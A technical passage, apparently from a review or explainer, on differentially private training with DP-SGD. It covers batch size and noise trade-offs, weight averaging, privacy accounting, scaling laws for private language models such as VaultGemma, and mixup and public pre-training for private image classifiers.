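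Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raises the sampling rate from about 0.6% to 9%. At the same ε, this requires more noise, fewer steps or both. Accuracy still improves, mainly because each step divides the noise by a much larger number of images. De and colleagues found that accuracy on the 16-layer network kept rising up to a batch size of 16,384, for a total gain of about eight points. In the ablation, the larger batch raised training accuracy more than validation accuracy, widening the gap between them from 1.6 to 3.4 points.

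Weight averaging reduces the effect of noise after it has entered the weights. Each noisy step moves the weights partly at random, and an average over many steps cancels some of this movement. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and updates it after each step t:

w̄ₜ = dₜ·w̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − dₜ)·wₜ, with dₜ = min(0.9999, (1 + t)/(10 + t))

Training continues from w, and the trainer releases w̄ at the end. The factor dₜ starts low so that the random initial weights soon have little influence on the average. It would take about 90,000 steps to reach its maximum, the nominal decay rate of 0.9999. The final CIFAR-10 runs had at most about 2,500 steps, so that rate never took effect. Under the formula that applied instead, about 60% of the average comes from the last tenth of training.

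Averaging raised validation accuracy by 1.3 points and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 points to 0.2. The length of the averaging window can also matter. In simulated ImageNet runs, Sander and colleagues gained a further 1.1 to 1.2 points by lowering the decay rate from 0.99999 to 0.999, which gives more weight to recent steps.

### What the recipe leaves out

Non-private training of image networks commonly uses dropout, a learning rate that falls during the run, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. De and colleagues used none of these, nor momentum. Weight decay and dropout lowered accuracy even on the training images, and reducing the learning rate did not help.

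Weight decay and dropout counter overfitting, but these private networks underfit. Even with the finished recipe, the network classified only 81.5% of its training images correctly when the privacy budget ran out, so anything that slowed learning was likely to do harm. De and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that methods that help an ordinary network reach high training accuracy in fewer steps are likely to improve a private network's test accuracy. Weight averaging reduces the effect of noise late in training, much as a falling learning rate does, but without making the steps smaller.

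The rule has exceptions. De and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, a language model, in which weight decay improved private training with Adam.

### Test accuracy at different privacy budgets

De and colleagues tuned the learning rate and noise multiplier separately for each ε on the validation images, then retrained on all 50,000 training images for the official test. The table compares their networks with an earlier method by Tramèr and Boneh (2021), which uses handcrafted ScatterNet features, and with DP-RandP, a later method from *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023). All the results use δ = 10⁻⁵.

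| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet features | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | – | – | – |
| Wide-ResNet, 16 layers | 56.8% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 71.9% | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| Wide-ResNet, 40 layers | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| DP-RandP, 16 layers | 72.3% | 77.3% | – | 81.9% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

Before the work of De and colleagues, the highest accuracy for budgets up to ε = 8 was 71.7%, which Klause and colleagues reached at ε = 7.5 with a nine-layer residual network. The 40-layer Wide-ResNet improved on this by 9.7 points. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, however, both Wide-ResNets were still less accurate than models trained on ScatterNet features.

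A ScatterNet passes each image through fixed wavelet filters, which respond to patterns such as edges at particular scales and orientations. The designer chooses the filters in advance, so they reveal nothing about the training data. Tramèr and Boneh used DP-SGD to train only a linear classifier or a small convolutional network on the filters' output.

This head start is valuable at a small ε. At ε = 1, the 16-layer Wide-ResNet could take only 875 steps, with a noise multiplier of 10, compared with 2,468 steps and a noise multiplier of 3 at ε = 8. In those 875 very noisy steps, it had to learn both useful features and how to classify them, while the ScatterNet method only had to learn the classification. De and colleagues likewise attribute the ScatterNet method's lead to its good performance after a small number of updates.

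ScatterNet's fixed features cannot adapt to the data, which limits its accuracy. Even without privacy, the method reaches only 71% according to De and colleagues, or 73.8% according to Tang and colleagues. A larger privacy budget therefore soon stops improving its accuracy, and the 40-layer Wide-ResNet overtakes it at ε = 3.

Tang and colleagues observed the same pattern with features that a network had learned from synthetic images. A linear classifier trained on these frozen features reached 57.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1, about what the 16-layer Wide-ResNet achieves at ε = 1, but only 74.05% without noise. Keeping the features fixed thus seems to explain both the advantage at small ε and the limited accuracy without noise, whether the features are hand-designed or learned.

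### Do large networks fail under DP-SGD?

Researchers expected noise to overwhelm large networks, so they turned to small networks, handcrafted features, and methods that reduce the number of dimensions receiving noise.

De and colleagues trained the 40-layer Wide-ResNet, which has about 8.9 million weights, to 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and a batch size of 16,384. The noise vector in each step was about 28,000C long, while the sum of the clipped gradients could be at most 16,384C long. The length of the noise vector is a poor guide to accuracy because most of the noise points in directions unrelated to the gradient, and independent draws partly cancel over many steps, while the useful part of the gradient tends to accumulate.

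In its summary of the work, DeepMind (2022) concludes that DP-SGD can train much deeper networks than researchers had thought, as long as the gradients are well-behaved. Even then, the extra depth improved accuracy at ε = 8 only with averaging over augmented copies.

The test results don't show how much the extra depth contributed, because the 40-layer network was also trained with batches four times as large and twice as many copies per image. Part of the 1.9-point difference at ε = 8 may come from this extra computation. At ε = 1, the two networks were within half a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs.

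The older view therefore still has some support for networks trained from random weights at small privacy budgets, where a simple classifier on fixed features beat both deep networks. Among networks pretrained on public images, De and colleagues found that larger ones did better even at small ε.

### The best results as of 2026

Mokhtari and colleagues still name DP-RandP, a method by Tang and colleagues, as the state of the art on CIFAR-10 without public training data. Tang and colleagues kept De and colleagues' 16-layer network and training recipe, but first trained the network on images generated by a random process, in this case an untrained image generator. These images contain no private data, so this stage uses none of the privacy budget. They then used a small part of the budget to train the final classification layer alone, and the rest to train the whole network.

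The better starting weights account for most of the improvement. Without the separate stage for the final layer, accuracy was 69.0% at ε = 1 and 84.5% at ε = 8, compared with 56.8% and 79.5% for the same architecture trained from random weights. The separate stage added 3.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.8 at ε = 8.

DP-RandP counts as training from scratch only because it uses no real photographs before the private ones. Among methods that start from random weights, the one from Klause and colleagues reached 82.5% at ε = 8 by combining De and colleagues' techniques with an extra normalisation layer after each residual block. Tang and colleagues also cite 81.6% for an equivariant network, whose filters have symmetries such as rotation built in.

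Some newer papers use weaker baselines. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reports 71.4% accuracy at ε = 8 for a new optimiser on the 16-layer Wide-ResNet, against 71.0% for its own DP-SGD baseline. De and colleagues had obtained 79.5% with DP-SGD on the same architecture three years earlier.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reports 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. These much higher figures are not comparable, because the method provides a weaker form of privacy that protects only the images and treats the labels as public. It also randomises the network's output probabilities instead of its gradients. It isn't obvious that this protects the released weights, since computing the gradient from the randomised output uses the private image again.

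## Choosing batch size, noise and number of steps on ImageNet

Researchers can search for the best batch size, noise multiplier and number of steps on CIFAR-10 by training a private network many times, but full-size runs on ImageNet take too long for this. Sander and colleagues found a simple formula that predicts ε well enough to plan a run by hand, and used the same reasoning to tune with a small fraction of the usual compute.

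### The total amount of noise

The formula compares what one image contributes over the whole of training with the noise added over the same period. Suppose every gradient has length C after clipping. An image enters a batch with probability q, and the algorithm divides its gradient by the batch size B, so the image contributes qC/B per step on average. Over S steps this adds up to SqC/B. The noise in each averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B. Independent draws partly cancel, so the total noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to √S·σC/B. The squared ratio of the two totals is q²S/σ², and Sander and colleagues define η² as half of it:

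η² = q²S / (2σ²)

Here η is a signal-to-noise ratio, not the learning rate. They call its inverse, 1/η, the total amount of noise (TAN).

To get from η to ε, they use Rényi divergences, which measure how far apart the outputs with and without one example are. There is one divergence for each order α above 1, and they add up from step to step, like the moments that Abadi and colleagues tracked. When σ is large, one step contributes about αq²/(2σ²), so S steps contribute αη². The standard conversion then gives, for any α,

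ε ≈ αη² + log(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The accountant picks the α that makes this smallest, which is 1 + √log(1/δ)/η. Substituting it gives

ε ≈ η² + 2η·√log(1/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm.

For ImageNet, Sander and colleagues started from batch size B = 16,384, noise σ = 2.5, S = 72,000 steps and δ = 8·10⁻⁷. With about 1.28 million training images, q is 0.0128, so η² is 0.0128² × 72,000 / 12.5, or about 0.94, and η is about 0.97. The square root of log(1/δ) is 3.75. The formula gives ε ≈ 0.94 + 2 × 0.97 × 3.75 ≈ 8.2, while the accountant gives 7.97.

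Doubling B doubles q, so dividing the number of steps S by four leaves η unchanged, since (2q)² · (S/4) = q²S. For B = 32,768 and S = 18,000 at the same σ, the accountant gives ε = 8.00. The new run needs half as many gradient computations as the original.

### The rise in ε at low noise

The approximation holds only for σ above about 2. When Sander and colleagues plotted ε against σ with η held constant, ε was flat for σ above 2, rose as σ fell below 2, and increased sharply near 0.5. They call this a "privacy wall".

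The wall appears because random sampling protects an example only if the noise hides which batches contained it. With little noise, a single batch can reveal that the example was used, and its absence from all the others no longer protects it. According to an analysis that Sander and colleagues cite, the rise typically begins when q·α·e^(α/(2σ²)) exceeds 1. In the ImageNet run, α is about 4.9 and the expression is about 0.09. If σ and B were both five times smaller, η would be the same, but the expression would be about 200.

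### Why very large batches work

With a small batch and σ well below 2, doubling both the batch size B and σ leaves the noise in the averaged gradient, σC/B, unchanged. Training proceeds much as before, but ε falls steeply, so the trainer can reduce the noise until ε returns to its old value. Once σ is above about 4, doubling both again hardly changes ε and doubles the computation. Sander and colleagues point out that most of the best earlier results used σ between 2 and 4, and argue that a blind search over batch sizes at fixed ε would probably end up there. However, De and colleagues' most accurate CIFAR-10 network used σ = 9.4, so the range is not a strict optimum.

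Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured the effect on a 16-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 4. They compared the length of the averaged, clipped gradient (the signal) with that of the noise vector during the first pass over the data.

| Batch size | σ | Noise | Signal, CIFAR-10 | Signal ÷ noise, CIFAR-10 | Signal ÷ noise, CIFAR-100 |
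|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 5.71 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 2.23 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 1.01 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.20 |

The batch grows 16-fold while σ grows less than threefold, so the noise in the averaged gradient falls by a factor of 5.7. The signal also becomes stronger on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Even with the largest batch, the norm of the noise on CIFAR-100 is five times that of the signal.

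In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) supported this argument with a proof that uses exact privacy accounting instead of an approximation. They split the variance of the private gradient into a part from the random choice of examples and a part from the added noise. The noise part is proportional to (σ/q)². They proved that, for a fixed privacy guarantee, the σ required becomes proportional to q as the number of steps grows without limit. The noise part therefore stops depending on the batch size, as the TAN formula implies, while the sampling part keeps falling as batches grow. For a limited number of steps, they found numerically that larger batches reduce the noise part as well.

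Small batches did well at equal noise on ImageNet, which shows that lower variance does not guarantee higher accuracy. Large batches seem to help mainly because they allow less noise at the same ε.

### Tuning at batch size 128

If training depends mainly on σ/B and the number of steps, two runs with the same values of both should behave similarly, even if one uses much less compute. Sander and colleagues cut B from 16,384 to 128 and σ from 2.5 to about 0.02, and kept all 72,000 steps. The noise in each averaged gradient stayed the same, but each step processed 1/128 as many images. Training took less than a day on one A100 GPU, compared with four days on 32 before the change.

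Because their σ is far below the wall, these runs serve only to choose the settings for one full-size run that meets the guarantee.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the batch size, so the small-batch runs overestimate the accuracy of the large-batch run they imitate. The trend was regular enough that a straight line fitted to the small-batch results could predict accuracy at large batch sizes. The best settings were also the same at batch sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, which suggests that they carry over to 16,384.

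Sander and colleagues followed the usual practice of not counting the hyperparameter search against the privacy budget. They acknowledge that their method requires nearly non-private training, which may not be allowed on sensitive data. Someone who can't train this way could tune on a similar public dataset instead.

### ImageNet from scratch

The full-size run used an NF-ResNet-50, a residual network designed to work without normalisation layers. The table gives test accuracy for training from random weights.

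| Run | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues (2022) | 13.2 | 6.2% |
| De and colleagues, as published | 8 | 32.4% |
| De and colleagues, as reproduced by Sander and colleagues | 8 | 30.2% |
| Settings tuned at small batch sizes | 7.97 | 36.1% |
| Same settings, B doubled, S divided by four, learning rate raised | 8.00 | 39.2% |

The improvement is 6.8 points over the published result and 9.0 over the reproduction. Of those 9.0 points, 5.9 came from a higher learning rate, a shorter window for weight averaging, and eight mildly altered copies of each image. In the simulation at batch size 128, the higher learning rate had added 1.0 point and all three changes together 5.2, so the simulation slightly underestimated their combined gain.

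The other 3.1 points came from taking fewer, less noisy steps. To choose the number of steps, Sander and colleagues compared four combinations with nearly the same η in low-compute runs without augmentation.

| Steps | Batch size in simulation | Learning rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 756 | 64 | −6.2 points |
| 18,000 | 512 | 32 | +1.3 points |
| 72,000 | 256 | 8 | – |
| 288,000 | 128 | 2 | −1.9 points |

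They scaled the learning rate inversely with the number of steps, so in every run the weights could move about the same total distance and accumulated about the same total noise. The runs differed mainly in how many steps they divided this distance into. At 9,000 steps, each step was presumably too large to follow the loss, and at 288,000, each relied on a very noisy gradient. The formula treats these four combinations as equivalent for privacy, but it does not predict which one trains best.

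Each full-size configuration was run only once, so the 3.1 points have no error bar. They are more than twice the 1.3 points the simulation predicted.

The 39.2% has proved hard to match. In 2026, Shanmugam and colleagues trained an NF-ResNet-50 from scratch with the same batch size and ε, and reached 24.6% with DP-SGD and 27.3% with their own optimiser. The gap between the two teams' DP-SGD results is more than five times the gain from the new optimiser, which shows how much accuracy depends on the rest of the training setup. Shanmugam and colleagues credit the best reported result to DiSK, a method that filters the noisy gradients over time.

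### The effect of more training data

If B, σ and S stay fixed, a larger training set lowers q and therefore ε, while the noise in each step stays the same. Sander and colleagues tested this by training a 16-layer Wide-ResNet on parts of CIFAR-10, with B = 4,096, σ = 3, 2,500 steps and no augmentation. The last column applies their formula to these settings, with δ = 1/N.

| Training images | Test accuracy | ε, as published | ε from the formula |
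|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59.9% | 150.3 | 150 |
| 25,000 | 71.1% | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| 40,000 | 72.9% | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 50,000 | 74.0% | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Doubling the data from 25,000 to 50,000 images roughly halved ε and raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The published ε for 40,000 images is probably too low, though this does not affect the conclusion. Going from 40,000 to 50,000 images lowers q by a fifth and should lower ε by about as much.

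On ImageNet, going from half the training set to all of it lowers ε from about 18 to about 8, according to the formula. It also raised accuracy by 1.3 points, close to the 1.5 predicted by a simulation that took little compute. For a team that can collect it, more data improves both privacy and accuracy, whereas the choice of batch size and number of steps only trades one resource for another.

### Scaling laws for private language models

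Sander and colleagues tried to save computation during tuning but did not treat it as a limit on the final run. For large language models it is a limit, because a larger batch leaves less computation for a bigger model or more steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation among batch size, model size and number of steps in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

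They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. As in the ImageNet simulations, they varied the noise in the averaged gradient directly. Every run used a batch size of 1,024, and they then used a privacy accountant to compute which combinations of ε, batch size and dataset size would produce that much noise. They could therefore use one set of runs to predict the loss for almost any privacy budget.

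The table shows some of the predicted best configurations, assuming that each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Each row uses roughly the amount of computation after which adding more helps little. Lower loss is better.

| People in the data | ε | Batch size | Steps | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 8,200 | 2,500 | 4.6 million | 5.89 |
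| 1 million | 4 | 23,000 | 6,500 | 19 million | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 1 | 78,000 | 9,600 | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 220,000 | 11,000 | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 1 | 220,000 | 58,000 | 130 million | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 880,000 | 49,000 | 330 million | 1.66 |

As on ImageNet, more data helps a lot. Training on data from ten million people at ε = 1 gives a lower loss than training on data from one million at ε = 4. Increasing only one of the privacy budget, the data and the computation soon brings diminishing returns, because one of the other two becomes the bottleneck.

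The best private models are also surprisingly small. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model has about 100 million weights with privacy and about 10 billion without. Non-private models are usually trained on about 20 tokens per weight, while for ε between 1 and 10 the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than without noise. In the comparisons by McKenna and colleagues, the best configurations reached a similar loss to plausible alternatives with 5 to 100 times less computation.

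These predictions are based on small batches and the assumption that only the noise in the averaged gradient matters. McKenna and colleagues tested this assumption and found the same puzzling effect as Sander and colleagues. At one medium noise level, their smallest model predicted 43.6% of the masked words correctly when trained with batches of 128, but only 36.7% with batches of 8,192. They ruled out a poorly chosen learning rate and worse generalisation, and saw the same pattern in separate software, but could not explain it. The effect was weaker in a larger model, and batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, so the predictions for very large batches may be only slightly too optimistic.

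Batch size can also change how much protection a given ε provides. With ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁸ and a fixed amount of computation, McKenna and colleagues found batch sizes with almost the same predicted loss but substantially different theoretical vulnerability to membership inference. This is possible because ε describes the guarantee at only one value of δ. A trainer can therefore choose the least vulnerable of several batch sizes with similar predicted loss.

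### VaultGemma

Google used an extended version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, an openly released language model with a billion weights, trained privately from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens and σ = 0.614, for a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1·10⁻¹⁰. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about 50,000 per weight, on 2,048 TPU chips. The final loss was within 1% of the value predicted by the scaling laws.

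The noise multiplier σ is well below 2, where the TAN formula fails. If the 13 trillion tokens in the dataset fill about 12.7 billion sequences, the formula gives an ε of about 0.14, roughly a fourteenth of the real value. The low σ may still be reasonable, because reaching σ = 2 with the same noise in the averaged gradient would take batches more than three times as large, and therefore more than three times the computation for the same number of steps. Keeping σ above 2 is good advice only when enough computation is available for the larger batches.

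Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
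| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

They conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma still scores almost nine points below GPT-2. Its largest gap to Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, perhaps because the model has to learn many facts from only a few sequences each, and DP-SGD limits what it can learn from any one sequence. Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

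To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model they compared had produced some. But the formal guarantee covers one sequence, not one person or document. The sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. It also treats the parts of a document separately if the document spans several sequences.

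### How little noise is too little

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that below a certain noise level the leakage is real, at least against the adversary that differential privacy assumes. Against that adversary, the privacy wall is therefore not just a product of loose accounting.

They consider one pass over shuffled data in M batches, with each example in exactly one batch. The adversary sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the clipped gradients except the target's. Subtracting that sum leaves M noise values, one of which also contains the target's gradient if the target was in the data. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the gradient shifts that value by up to 1/σ, while the largest of M pure noise values is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). If the shift is larger than this, the adversary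 can check whether any value exceeds 1/σ. This test finds the target at least half the time and, with M = 390, raises a false alarm in at most 12% of cases.

To state the result, Ertan and van Dijk plot the adversary's lowest possible false-negative rate against the false-positive rate. Random guessing gives a straight line, and κ is the greatest distance between the adversary's curve and that line, from 0 for perfect privacy to about 0.71 for none. They prove that at least one of the following must hold:

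σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

For M = 390, either the noise multiplier σ is at least 0.29 or κ is at least 0.31. If each example instead enters each batch independently with probability 1/M, the threshold for σ stays the same, but the lower bound on κ is multiplied by about 0.63 because the probability that an example is never drawn is about 1/e.

More data barely lowers this threshold. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images. Reaching the threshold is also not enough for good privacy. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and σ = 0.29, an accountant for shuffled data gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. The theorem covers only a single pass. How κ grows over several passes is an open question, but κ cannot shrink, because the adversary could ignore everything after the first pass.

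Ertan and van Dijk also argue that this much noise already causes a severe loss of accuracy. When they added clipping and noise at σ = 0.29, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes in batches of 128 fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. But they kept most settings from non-private training, and the small batch caused much of the loss. With batches of 512 and slightly more noise, the same network reached 61.9%. De and colleagues' 16-layer network reached 79.5% at ε = 8 with a noise multiplier ten times as high as in the ResNet-18 run with batches of 128. Because it used batches of 4,096, the noise in its averaged gradient was only about a third as large. The threshold therefore doesn't limit accuracy for someone who can use large batches.

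The theorem rules out tuning with small batches and σ near 0.2 in the hope that better accounting will later certify the result. The successful configurations use σ well above this limit. Even VaultGemma's σ is 0.614, against a threshold of about 0.22 for the roughly 25,000 batches in one pass over its data.

The theorem leaves open how much an attacker can learn from the final weights alone. Sander and colleagues also believe that the privacy wall is real for anyone who sees every update. They note that stronger protection when the intermediate updates stay hidden had so far been proved only for convex models, which exclude deep networks.

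## Mixup, synthetic images and public pre-training

Mixup, a common augmentation in non-private training, blends two training images. A blend therefore does not come from a single private image, as averaging before clipping requires. With x₀ and x₁ for the images, y₀ and y₁ for their labels (written as vectors of class probabilities) and λ for a random weight between 0 and 1, the blend is

x = λ·x₀ + (1 − λ)·x₁ and y = λ·y₀ + (1 − λ)·y₁

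With λ = 0.7, mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a dog image and labels the result "70% cat, 30% dog". *DP-Mix* (Bao, Pittaluga et al., 2023) adapts mixup to DP-SGD, first by blending augmented copies of one image and then by adding synthetic images to the blend.

### Why blending two images doubles the sensitivity

Suppose a batch contains images a and b, and the trainer adds their blend as a third example. Removing b takes two clipped gradients out of the sum, its own and the blend's. Both can have length C and point the same way, so the sensitivity is 2C. Training only on blends does not lower the sensitivity, because without b, image a has to blend with some other image. The new blend's gradient may point in the opposite direction to the old one's, which again moves the sum by 2C.

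Bao and colleagues tested whether Mixup raises accuracy enough to offset the extra noise. They grouped CIFAR-10 images into pairs, clipped the average gradient of each pair, and trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that clipping in pairs requires four times as much noise in the averaged gradient. Pairing alone lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 49.7%, and Mixup raised it only to 50.1%. That 0.4-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, although Bao and colleagues call it a clear benefit of Mixup.

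### Blending copies of one image

Their first repair, DP-Mix-Self, blends only copies of the same image. For each private image in the batch, the software does the following.

1. It makes 16 copies with random crops and flips.
2. It picks two copies at random and blends them, and repeats this about 16 times.
3. It averages the gradients of all the copies and blends, clips the average to length C, and adds it to the noisy sum.

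The image still contributes one vector of length at most C, so the noise stays the same. The label also stays the same, which makes this a loose version of Mixup. Most blends are mild, since one copy makes up at least 90% of the blend about two-thirds of the time under the distribution Bao and colleagues use for λ.

They compared DP-Mix-Self with plain averaging over augmented copies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. They trained the models from random weights at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Blending improved accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was from 62.9% to 64.6% at ε = 2, which is still below the 64.9% that De and colleagues had published for the same architecture without blending. Better evidence comes from a rerun in De and colleagues' code, where blending raised accuracy from 56.3% to 57.1% at ε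 = 1 and from 79.4% to 80.0% at ε = 8.

Blending improves accuracy beyond the effect of using more copies. At ε = 8, Bao and colleagues reached 78.8% accuracy with 16 plain copies, 78.4% with 32, and 79.8% with 16 plain copies and 16 blends. De and colleagues, by contrast, had found that accuracy kept rising up to 32 copies. Colour changes, rotations, blurring and other standard alterations helped less than blending and sometimes lowered accuracy.

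It is less clear why blending works. Bao and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance between the altered and the original CIFAR-10 images. It was 3.1 with blending and 6.0 with colour changes, which fits Sander and colleagues' finding that mild alterations work best. But crops and flips alone had a smaller distance, 2.6, and gave lower accuracy than blending. Gradient sizes also varied less with blending, which may make training more stable. In the case Bao and colleagues timed, the method lengthened a run from just over two hours to seven and a half.

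### Blending with synthetic images

DP-Mix-Diff adds images from a public text-to-image model. Before training, the model generates as many images as the private dataset contains, using the prompt "a photo of a" followed by a class name. For each private image in a batch, the method adds a few random synthetic images to the private image's augmented copies, then blends random pairs from this pool, so a blend can now combine two different labels. The synthetic images do not depend on the private data, so they use none of the privacy budget, and everything in a private image's pool still goes into one clipped gradient.

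Bao and colleagues tested both versions on networks pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, and trained only a new final layer with DP-SGD. The text-to-image model was trained on the same collection, so the synthetic images added no new data source. The table shows test accuracy for a vision transformer.

| Dataset | Plain copies, ε = 1 | DP-Mix-Self, ε = 1 | DP-Mix-Diff, ε = 1 | Plain copies, ε = 8 | DP-Mix-Self, ε = 8 | DP-Mix-Diff, ε = 8 |
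|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.3% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| EuroSAT | 93.3% | 94.3% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 89.7% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 72.7% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Oxford Pet (breeds) | 72.2% | 72.5% | 83.2% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.4% |

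Synthetic images help most at ε = 1 on Caltech 256 and Oxford Pet, which have only about a hundred training images per class. Bao and colleagues also used 24 synthetic images per private image on these two datasets, compared with two in most other cases. Most of the advantage is gone by ε = 8. On EuroSAT, synthetic images reduce accuracy, probably because the model generates poor satellite images. The Fréchet inception distance between real and synthetic images was 164 for EuroSAT and 25 for Caltech 256.

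To test how well synthetic images substitute for real ones, Bao and colleagues split each private dataset in half and treated one half as public. On Caltech 256 at ε = 2, the vision transformer reached 76.0% accuracy with no outside images, 81.9% with synthetic images and 82.3% with the real public half. Ordinary training on the synthetic images before the private stage worked badly, giving 81.5% accuracy on the full Caltech 256 dataset at ε = 2, compared with 91.8% for DP-Mix-Diff and 89.7% for plain copies.

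In another ablation, Bao and colleagues removed the copies of the private image from the pool and blended only synthetic images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1 was 80.9%, higher than with plain copies of the private images and only 1.1 points below DP-Mix-Diff. By their description, no private image affects the gradients in this variant, so it would not need any noise. Most of the classifier's accuracy at ε = 1 could therefore have come from public data.

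### Fine-tuning networks trained on public data

Pre-training on public images brings much larger gains than any augmentation. The trainer first trains a network on public images without noise, then fine-tunes it on the private images with DP-SGD. As with ScatterNet features, DP-SGD then doesn't have to learn image features from scratch.

The table shows the main results De and colleagues obtained this way in 2022. JFT is an internal Google collection of labelled web images, with 300 million images in one version and four billion in another.

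| Private data | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network, fine-tuned without privacy | From random weights, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | – | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 70.3% | 81.8% | – | – |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| Places-365 (scenes) | JFT-300M | – | 55.1% | 57.0% | – |

With a pre-trained network, private training at ε = 8 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Even at ε = 0.1, the network reached 77.6%, about twice the best result at ε = 8 without pre-training.

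The trainer can fine-tune the whole network or only its final layer. Keeping the other layers fixed again helped at a small privacy budget but limited accuracy at a larger one. On CIFAR-100, training only the final layer gave 70.3% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 67.4% for training all layers. At ε = 8, it gave 77.6%, compared with 81.8% for all layers. In all these experiments, networks that did better on the public data also did better after private fine-tuning.

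In their 2023 follow-up, Berrada and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy at ε = 8 to 88.5% with a network of 947 million weights, 1.4 points below the same network's accuracy without privacy. They also pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on chest X-rays. There they measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random image with a given finding higher than a random image without it, which is 50% for guessing.

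| Chest X-ray dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network without privacy | Best published without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% |

Earlier studies had found that private training widens differences in accuracy between groups of people. Berrada and colleagues checked this on MIMIC-CXR by grouping patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and subtracting each group's AUC from the overall AUC. Over 20 runs, the gaps at ε = 8 were on average about as large as those of non-private models with similar accuracy. The comparison was noisier for small groups. They advise checking each application separately, since a group may need a minimum size to be served equally well.

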